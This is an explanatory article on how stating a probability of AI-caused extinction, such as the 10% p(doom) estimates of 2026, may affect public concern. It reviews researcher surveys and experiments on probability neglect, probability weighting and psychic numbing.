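# How putting a number on catastrophic risk affects public and policymaker urgency

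## The ten percent estimate and the claims made about its effect

Researchers in risk communication have long asked whether a warning works better with a probability in it. The question matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the researchers who warn that AI could end human life attach a percentage to the warning. People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as doom and over how many years. Commentators also disagree about how the percentage affects people who hear it. It might make the danger feel remote and debatable, set a level of concern that words leave vague, or make little difference once people are afraid.

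On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he added, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned the day before and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The two posts drew a political reaction within days. Hubinger offered the figure as his own view, not Anthropic's. He rated the risk from the models then available as low, according to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*.

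Inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare the figure with the risks of a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, where almost nobody would accept one chance in ten, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to prevent it. But the two audiences' views overlap more than this suggests. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". The number's contribution to the public alarm of September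 2026 also cannot be isolated, because the people who read Hubinger's percentage also read that a colleague had quit and that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the ablest humans.

### Where the figures come from

P(doom) can't be derived from past cases because there are none. Most of the figures in circulation are one person's judgment, which is why critics dismiss them as guesses. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technique behind current AI, at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts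 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers for such judgments in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the latest round, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. The political commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of their probability estimates for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning that a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1% or below and another quarter put it at 25% or above.

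The mean was about 18%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist can therefore accurately headline the same survey as "10%" or "18%". AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew addresses. The answers were 21 months old on publication, so they predate most of what alarmed people in 2026.

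In earlier rounds, answers varied with the wording of the question. For the 2023 round, described in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment: a general one, one about human inability to control AI, and one limited to the next 100 years. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The median answer to the general version was 5% that year, half the figure in the following round.

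People can now also get the 10% figure from chatbots. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general survey question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers largely reflect published polls and developers' training choices. Someone who asks a chatbot for a p(doom) will therefore probably get a figure near Hubinger's, and an impression of more agreement than exists among human experts.

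### Different events and different periods

Two people who both say "10%" may be talking about different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction in the strict biological sense if anyone survived. Some well-publicised figures concern far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing colleagues' reasoning. Its 272 participants considered catastrophes of the order of a million deaths. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered an event with as few as fifty deaths.

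The estimates also come with different conditions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives no time period for his estimate in an essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave an estimate that holds only if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

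| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in CBS News | AI kills all humans | next decade | above 10% |
| Amodei, in Axios | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
| Irving | "we all die" | none given | about 50% |
| Williams, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | three years | 70% |
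| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | extinction or similar disempowerment | none given | median 10% |
| Delphi panel, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Expert panel, in Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to the end of 2050 | median 62% |

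The period attached to an estimate also changes as people repeat it. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) keeps "within the next decade", but the summary above it uses "this decade", and the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the date as 2030. If the danger were equal in every year, a 10% risk would mean about 1% a year over ten years, about 2.4% a year through the end of 2030, or about 0.14% a year over the rest of the century.

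### Three hypotheses about the effect

One hypothesis is that numbers reduce urgency, so people who read a warning with a probability in it will report less worry, or less support for a policy, than people who read the same warning without one. This could happen in two ways. A percentage may turn a picture of people dying into a calculation and so weaken affect, the quick good or bad feeling that guides how people judge a risk. It also gives sceptics a figure to dispute. Coxon comes close to the first idea when he complains that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, though he meant their tone in general, not percentages. Shendruk's essay is an example of the second, since she calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" and moves on to the harms AI causes today.

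A rival hypothesis is that numbers anchor concern, meaning that a number seen earlier pulls later numerical judgments toward it. If anchoring governs responses to p(doom), people who hear 10% will end up more concerned than people who hear 1%, and people who hear 50% will be more concerned still. Shendruk also gives a reason to expect this, which is that the percentage "sounds scientific" and lends authority to what she considers a wild claim. Her two observations are compatible, since some readers may trust the figure while others suspect it of implying knowledge that nobody has.

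An anchor can lower concern as well as raise it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Someone who takes "likely" to mean a chance above one half has reason to feel relieved on learning that a worried insider puts it at a little over 10%. Anchoring would then look like draining, because adding the number would lower that reader's concern. Only a comparison between numbers of different sizes could distinguish the two effects.

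The remaining hypothesis is probability neglect, in which people respond to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is. It predicts the same response to a 1% chance of extinction as to a 10% chance. Some people close to the AI debate think the exact figure should count for little. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, said of the 2023 results that a "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that chances of 2% and 17% "prompt very similar policy responses", because in both cases the task is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. These are reasoned positions about what the figure is good for, whereas probability neglect holds that fear makes people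 disregard the figure whether or not they have such a reason, though the two would look alike in a poll.

None of these writers tested how a number affects an audience. Some of the hypotheses could be true together. For example, adding a percentage could lower worry by the same amount whatever its size, so numbers would reduce urgency and people would also neglect their size. Anchoring and neglect do conflict, because anchoring predicts that raising the estimate from 1% to 10% would change how worried people are, and neglect predicts that it would not.

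### What an experiment can vary and measure

Hubinger's post contains material for an experiment. Its first sentence is a warning without a number, and its second adds a percentage. A researcher could vary whether participants see a number by showing half of them only the first sentence and the other half both. Replacing ">10%" with ">1%" or ">50%" would vary the number's size, and writing "more than 1 in 10" would vary its format without changing the probability.

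Statements in the news differ in more than whether they include a number. In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning had no number, but it also came from a different person than the ten percent estimate and concerned a different event and a shorter period. Any difference in how the public reacted to the two statements would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of giving a percentage.

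"Urgency" covers four separate outcomes: worry, the priority a person gives the issue, support for a policy, and action. A message could raise a reader's worry from four to five on a seven-point scale without changing her vote. Surveys of AI researchers show that these outcomes can differ. Portfolio reports that 43% of researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey considered a catastrophe caused by AI a matter for substantial or extreme concern, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Yet they split evenly on the pace of AI development, with 34% preferring it faster and 34% slower. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The 3% does not contradict the 43%, because the samples and questions differ and a person can consider a danger serious without ranking it first.

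Action is even further removed from the estimate. Coxon resigned, while Nanda, who puts the risk at 10% or more, stays at Google DeepMind. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Members of the public also keep using chatbots while telling pollsters that AI may destroy humanity, which SmarterArticles treats as a puzzle. This is weak evidence of indifference, though, because one person giving up a chatbot does not change the odds of extinction. Legislators can act in other ways, such as by introducing a bill or voting for one.

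### The expected-deaths benchmark

Researchers can use expected deaths as a standard for judging whether people respond too much or too little to the size of a probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so for an event that would kill all of them, a 10% probability corresponds to 820 million expected deaths (0.10 × 8.2 billion) and a 1% probability to 82 million. These figures are averages over possible futures, in each of which the event either happens or does not. By this standard, a proportionate response would be ten times as strong at 10% as at 1%. Counting the future generations whom extinction would prevent does not change that ratio, because it multiplies both figures by the same factor.

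The absolute amounts hold only for estimates of extinction, such as Hubinger's statement. They do not apply to the AI Impacts median, which also includes futures in which people survive but lose control over their affairs. A 10% probability of a million deaths, the Delphi study's threshold, gives 100,000 expected deaths, 1/8,200 of the figure for extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts that study's 10% next to Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans, and a reader who remembers only the percentage will think they are the same finding.

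Scaling urgency in proportion to risk is a benchmark, and a sensible person may have good reasons to depart from it. Suppose a policy would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, and a voter considers its downsides as bad as five million deaths. Cutting the probability from 10% to 9% saves 82 million expected lives, and cutting it from 1% to 0.9% saves 8.2 million. Both figures exceed five million, so she should support the policy in both cases, and her support will be the same. Regulators often use thresholds, which have the same effect. Many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and a 50% chance would fall into the same class.

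Trust also matters, because a listener may treat an expert's figure as evidence and weigh it against her own view. Someone who starts at 5% and gives both estimates equal weight will move to 7.5% on hearing 10% and to 3% on hearing 1%, a ratio of two and a half. Nobody can feel ten times as afraid on demand, and a seven-point scale could not record a tenfold difference in worry. Careful readers can therefore give equal responses to 1% and 10%, just as people who neglect the probability would. An experimenter can separate the two groups by raising the policy's cost. If the policy above cost the equivalent of twenty million deaths, a voter who attends to the probability would back it at 10% and reject it at 1%, while one who neglects the probability would give the same answer both times.

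## Experiments that change the size of the probability

For decades, psychologists and economists have tested whether people respond to a danger in proportion to its probability by changing the stated probability while keeping the harm the same. They have mostly found responses far weaker than proportional. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) named the extreme case "probability neglect" and attributes it mainly to strong emotion, though he does not claim that people ignore likelihood altogether. Large differences in probability often change what people do, but far less than standard economic theory predicts. The hazards in these experiments are mostly electric shocks, cancer and lost money, so the results bear on AI only by analogy.

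### Risk as feelings

Most theories of choice assume that a person judges how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, and then combines the two. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that immediate feelings about a risk, such as fear and dread, also affect behaviour. These feelings depend on things that have little effect on the calculation, such as how vividly a person can picture the outcome or whether she has lived through something like it. When the feelings and the calculation conflict, people often act on the feelings. For example, someone may accept that a plane crash is extremely unlikely and still take the train out of fear.

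On their account, fear comes from mental images, which depend little on probability. A person's image of winning the lottery is about the same whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, but the images of winning $10,000 and $10 million are very different. Fear should therefore grow with the size of the harm and hardly at all with its likelihood. Zero is the exception, because people have no reason to picture an event that cannot happen. Raising the chance from zero to a small number should alarm people, and raising it further should add little.

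In some laboratory studies, participants waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock while experimenters measured their heart rate and skin conductance. Participants who expected a stronger shock showed more arousal, but the stated probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study of risky investments, in which Weber and Hsee asked participants the highest price they would pay and how worried they would be until they knew the result. The probabilities of gain and loss affected the prices but had no statistically significant effect on the worry ratings. If the same holds for AI, a higher p(doom) could raise support for a policy without making people more worried.

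It is less clear whether people picture extinction from AI vividly. Hubinger's sentence about AI killing all humans does not describe how that would happen. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast floods with terrorism. Floods call up pale images, and people tend to under-insure against them, whereas people offered more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for flight insurance covering death from any cause. Readers might respond to p(doom) as people do to terrorism if they have just watched a film about killer robots, or as people do to floods if they find the idea abstract.

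### Probability weighting

Economists describe the same pattern with a curve. They suppose that a person choosing between risks gives each outcome a decision weight, w(p), which may be larger or smaller than its probability p. Drazen Prelec proposed a widely used formula for the curve in 1998:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and α sets the curve's shape. At α = 1, the weight equals the probability. As α falls towards zero, the curve becomes steeper near 0% and 100% and flatter in between. A typical value for gambles over money is α = 0.65. For a 10% chance, −ln 0.1 is 2.30, which raised to the power 0.65 is 1.72, so the weight is exp(−1.72), or 0.18. The same steps give 0.07 for a 1% chance, so a tenfold difference in probability becomes a 2.7-fold difference in weight.

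| Stated probability | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 0.65 | Weight at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The last column shows a flatter curve, of the kind a frightening outcome might produce. Its α of 0.3 is illustrative and does not come from data on extinction. On this curve, a 10% chance gets only 1.3 times the weight of a 1% chance. Going from no chance to 1% adds 0.21 to the weight, and going from 1% to 10% adds 0.07. If sceptics had this curve, a campaigner would gain about three times as much by raising their estimate of the risk from zero to 1% as by raising it from 1% to 10%.

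The weighting curve's steep start also affects how people value policies. In a study by Viscusi and Magat that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut is twice as large. No realistic AI policy can guarantee zero risk. The curve implies that a law lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would be harder to win support for than one lowering it from 1% to zero, although both would prevent the same number of expected deaths.

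### Shocks, kisses and cash

Standard versions of the theory use one curve for all outcomes. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the curve is flatter in the middle for outcomes that provoke strong emotion. In one study, some participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The median payment was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, compared with $1 and $18 for the $20 loss. Multiplying the probability by 99 thus multiplied the median payment by 1.4 for the shock and by 18 for the money.

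*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a median payment of $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. Raising the chance of a shock from 99% to 100% therefore nearly doubled the median payment, while raising it from 1% to 99% added $3. Dividing the payments for the 1% and 99% chances by $19.86 gives rough decision weights of 0.35 and 0.50, which imply an even flatter curve than the last column of the table. At α = 0.1, the formula gives fairly close values of 0.31 and 0.53, and a 10% chance then weighs only 8% more than a 1% chance. The calculation is crude because each median comes from different people, but it shows how little the size of p(doom) would matter if people treated extinction as these participants treated an imagined shock.

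Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with pleasant outcomes. The chance of getting the reward affected students' valuations of a $500 tuition discount more than their valuations of a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome. In another study, participants choosing between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star tended to prefer the cash when both were certain and the kiss when both were unlikely. A single weighting curve cannot produce that reversal, because it would shrink the appeal of both prizes by the same factor.

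The reversal did not hold up in a much larger test. *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings, each with about half of a pool of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result for the choice between prizes as a failure. The difference was statistically significant but in the wrong direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87 where the hypothesis required a value above 1, and it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This counts against the claim that emotional outcomes in general flatten the curve. It does not count against the shock study, because the repeat concerned attractive prizes, and hope and fear may work differently. However, the shock study's striking result has not had a large replication.

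Psychologists have since looked for this difference in other choices, such as between medical treatments, and report that people make them differently than choices about losing money. Some suspect that people facing an emotional outcome stop combining its value with its probability at all. If so, no value of α would describe their choices, and someone who hears a p(doom) estimate would consider only whether the danger exists, not how likely it is.

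### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein used a more realistic hazard, asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for half the students and 1 in 100,000 for the other half. Within each half, some read only that the disease was cancer, and others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The students ticked one of seven amounts from $0 to "$800 or more". Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard in 2008.

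| Group | Mean payment at 1 in 1,000,000 (median) | Mean payment at 1 in 100,000 (median) | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome description | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain description | $59.21 ($25) | $241.25 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome description | $211.67 ($200) | $250.00 ($100) | 1.2 |

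A tenfold increase in risk did not produce anything near a tenfold increase in payment in any group. This finding does not depend on the gruesome wording, and it has stronger support than the claim that emotion makes the insensitivity worse. The ratios at both universities are consistent with that claim, but the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant at Chicago. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that it was significant at Harvard. The published version, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), states in its abstract that payments for the vividly described cancer "did not vary" with the risk. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 28 people, of whom 13 considered the larger risk and 15 the smaller.

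The answer sheet may also have compressed the ratios, because it had no $2,000 box for a student who ticked $200 for the smaller risk and wanted to pay ten times as much for the larger one. This would affect the gruesome versions most, because payments for the smaller risk were higher there. People face a similar limit outside the laboratory. Those who would already give most of what they can spare to avert a 1% risk of extinction cannot give ten times as much to avert a 10% risk.

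Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked each student in the same Harvard class how much money they would demand to accept either a certain electric shock or a 1% chance of one. The answers had real consequences, because the experiment would go ahead for anyone who demanded less than a price set by the experimenters. For a shock after class, the median demand was $50 in both cases. For a shock a year later, it was $100 for the certain shock and $50 for the 1% chance. The difference between the certain and the 1% shock was not statistically significant at either time. The groups had only 12 to 23 members, and a few enormous demands pulled the means far above the medians, so probability could still have had a twofold effect. A hundredfold effect is very implausible given these data.

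### Sunstein's advice and the values that expected losses omit

Sunstein concludes that regulators should consider probability even when the public does not. Zeckhauser and Sunstein propose cost-benefit analysis and central review of regulations as safeguards. Sunstein's advice on communication is more relevant to p(doom). He writes that a government that wants to raise concern about a genuine danger should describe the worst case and leave out statistics and probabilities. If it wants to calm people, changing the subject may work better than telling them how small the risk is. He gives the example of President Bush, who encouraged Americans to fly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by calling it patriotic rather than citing the odds.

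Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare two imaginary campaigns against drunk driving. One would tell drivers that they have a one in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal crash, and the other would show a car wrapped around a tree and a grieving family. They predict that the picture would work better, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their number is also so small that it might reassure drivers, whereas a one in ten chance of extinction would be unlikely to reassure anyone. Frightening pictures can also have unwanted effects. In a state fair study described by Loewenstein and colleagues, visitors who saw the most frightening film about smoking and lung cancer smoked less afterwards but were also less willing to have an X-ray.

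Paul Slovic, a psychologist of risk, and other scholars object to treating the public's response as an error. They hold that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that takes in matters a sum of expected deaths omits, such as whether the people at risk consented, whether they can control the danger, and whether others profit from it. Sunstein accepts that people hold such values and that some deserve weight in policy. But he doubts that they explain most disagreements between experts and the public, because he thinks ordinary people often don't know the facts and are more prone than experts to neglect probability.

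Whether these values can explain the experiments depends on whether they multiply what people will pay to remove a risk or add a fixed amount to it. Suppose a household would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk and $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. If it considers death from cancer twice as bad as other deaths, it will pay $20 and $200 to remove the same risks of cancer death, and the ratio stays at ten. If instead it would pay an extra $200 to stop a company from exposing it to any risk without consent, it will pay $210 and $300, a ratio of about 1.4. Because this value is attached to the imposition rather than the harm, it lowers the ratio even though the household has taken full account of the probability.

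In a study that Sunstein summarises, Sandman and colleagues (1998) compared responses to nuclear waste and radon. Nuclear waste provokes outrage because someone else creates the danger, while radon is a natural gas that seeps into houses. People responded to the nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The difference between waste and radon affected their responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein treats this as probability neglect, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein later acknowledged that people may instead want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that hardly depends on the probability. That explanation fits AI well. Coxon's complaint that companies are "gambling with our lives" is about having a risk imposed on us, and a person who shares it could reasonably be almost as angry at a 1% risk as at a 10% risk.

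Sunstein also limits his criticism to dangers to which people can assign probabilities. When they cannot, he allows that they "might do well to focus on the worst case". P(doom) falls between these two situations, because researchers do state probabilities, but Hinton, who gives one himself, says that nobody knows how to estimate it. Strict Bayesians would still act on a best guess. A listener who instead focuses on the worst outcome is following a recognised rule for decisions under uncertainty, but an experimenter could easily mistake this for neglecting probability out of fear.

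### Small probabilities treated as zero

People can also neglect probability by doing nothing about a risk. Sunstein says people tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe, and to disregard any risk in a situation they consider safe. His main evidence is an experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) on insurance against unlikely losses, in which the responses fell into two clusters. Some people treated the risk as essentially zero and would pay little or nothing, while others would pay far more than the expected loss.

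Averages can hide a split between people who ignore a small risk and people who overreact to it. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. If four people in five offer nothing for insurance and the fifth offers $50, the mean offer is $10, which matches the expected loss even though no individual offer does. A poll that reports average concern about AI could mislead in the same way, by combining people who dismiss the danger with people who are terrified of it.

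Whether a risk seems negligible can depend on the unit of exposure. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Over 40,000 trips, that comes to about 1%. Hubinger's estimate would also shrink if he gave it by the day, since a constant risk that adds up to 10% over a decade is about 1 in 35,000 a day. Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible for an individual with other things to worry about, but it makes less sense for a government, because a 1 in 500,000 risk of death to each of 200 million people means 400 expected deaths.

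Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that people had trouble telling small probabilities apart. Sunstein reports that their participants offered the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Offers were also much the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. These results can be explained without strong emotion, because each participant saw a single probability and few people know whether 1 in 68,000 is large or small for the hazard in question.

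The researchers got people to distinguish the probabilities by describing other situations for comparison and placing them on a scale of risk. The descriptions had to be detailed. Showing people two probabilities side by side is often not enough. In one British survey that Sunstein cites, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its probability varied widely. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Axios' comparison of AI with an airliner also gives people a comparison case for p(doom), but it evokes the horror of a plane crash, so any effect on an audience could come from a clearer number or a more vivid danger.

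### Where ten percent lies

A 10% probability is 65 times the largest probability Kunreuther and colleagues tested, which was 1 in 650. People who believe a 10% estimate probably won't dismiss it as too small to matter. Others may think the estimate is baseless, as Shendruk does, and treat the risk as zero, but they are then judging the estimate's source rather than its size.

The other kind of neglect is more likely to be a problem. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that changes within a broad middle range of probability hardly affect fear, and both weighting curves in the table have begun to flatten by 10%. On this evidence, an audience that accepts some risk of extinction would respond perhaps 1.1 to 2.7 times as strongly to 10% as to 1%. The difference between Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% would matter even less. This range is a guess about AI because it comes from curves for money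 and imagined shocks, but it is better supported than the assumption that people respond ten times as strongly to ten times the risk.

Most of these experiments are between-subjects studies, in which each participant sees one probability and the researchers compare groups. They show how people respond to a number on its own, such as when a reader sees p(doom) once in a headline. They cannot show what happens when a person's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 10%, or when a newspaper prints Hubinger's figure next to Amodei's. Readers who see both figures can compare them, and might treat the larger one as worse even if separate groups would have responded to the two alike.

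Hypothetical payments are also a problem because participants give nothing up. Sunstein expects people to attend to probability more once they notice what they lose by ignoring it. He cites a finding that frequent flyers, who would bear the expense and the queues most often, would pay less than others to reduce a small risk of an airline disaster. He adds that car prices reflect differences in the probability of serious harm that people might overlook in surveys. The Harvard shock experiment put money and pain at stake, yet the students still gave little attention to the odds. But its stakes were small and private, whereas the burden of slowing AI would fall on a whole society. None of these experiments varied both the price of protection and the probability of a catastrophe, so they cannot show whether people are neglecting probability or have reasoned that even a 1% risk is too high.

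## Experiments that change the number of victims

The idea that numbers make a warning less moving draws heavily on research into death tolls. In these experiments the harm is usually certain, and researchers vary how many people it affects or how they describe those people. The best-known results suggest that people care less about each victim as the total grows, and that statistics weaken sympathy for a person in need. Larger studies have failed to reproduce some of these results. The rest still concern how many people die, whereas a figure such as "ten percent" is the likelihood of an event in which everyone dies.

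### Psychic numbing

Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asks why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one child repeatedly ignore genocide. Part of his answer is psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows. If every life counts equally, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Slovic argues that feelings instead follow the kind of curve that describes the senses:

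value = N^β

In some studies of vision, people judge a light of four times the intensity to be only twice as bright, which fits an exponent of β = 0.5. If the value of saving lives follows the same exponent, saving one life has a value of 1 and saving a hundred has a value of 10. The 88th life adds about a twentieth as much value as the first.

That exponent comes from vision and is only an illustration. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) cite a study by Summers and colleagues that estimated an exponent of 0.32 for deaths in wars. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When Summers and colleagues presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the insensitivity almost vanished.

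| Lives | Value if all lives count equally | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 83 |
| 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | about 91,000 | about 1,500 |

By a count of lives, extinction is 8,200 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a million people. On the numbing curves, it is 91 times as bad at β = 0.5 and 18 times at β = 0.32. The last two ratios extend the curves far beyond the death toll of any war, so they only indicate how strong the numbing could be. Slovic does not defend the curve as a guide to what lives are worth. He considers it reasonable to value all lives equally, or to give extra weight to very large losses because they threaten a community's survival. Extinction would be the extreme case of such a loss.

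Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues that this insensitivity comes from the death tolls people are used to. They judge a toll by comparing it with others, and because most fatal events kill few people, they learn to tell small tolls apart much better than large ones. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths. If he is right, people also have little basis for feeling the difference between five billion deaths and eight billion, because nobody has lived through anything close.

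### Refugee camps and disease treatments

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested for numbing by holding the number of lives saved constant and varying the number at risk. They asked 162 students to imagine that a small country could send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees in Zaire. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 in camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 in camps of 250,000. They chose to send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These averages leave out students who mistakenly thought that the plane would save more lives in the small camps.

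The plane would meet 45% of the need for clean water among disease victims in a small camp and 2% in a large one, and the students seem to have responded to that proportion. A lower risk of riots over scarce water or of reinfection could also be a sensible reason to prefer the small camp. But of the 54 students in an earlier version of the experiment, only one mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the larger camp.

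In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a medical charity. They stated how many lives a treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds said the treatment had to save more lives when the disease was deadlier. The median in this group was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. 28% of the students gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

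The same students then ranked three treatments side by side after being told how many lives each would save. Most now preferred the treatment that would save the most lives, although it would save the smallest proportion of patients. Numbing was thus much weaker when people could compare the options directly. The experiments also give little reason to expect numbness about extinction itself, because an event that kills everyone affects the largest possible proportion of people.

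### One child or millions

Other studies compare statistics with a description of a single person. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some received a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. A third group received both.

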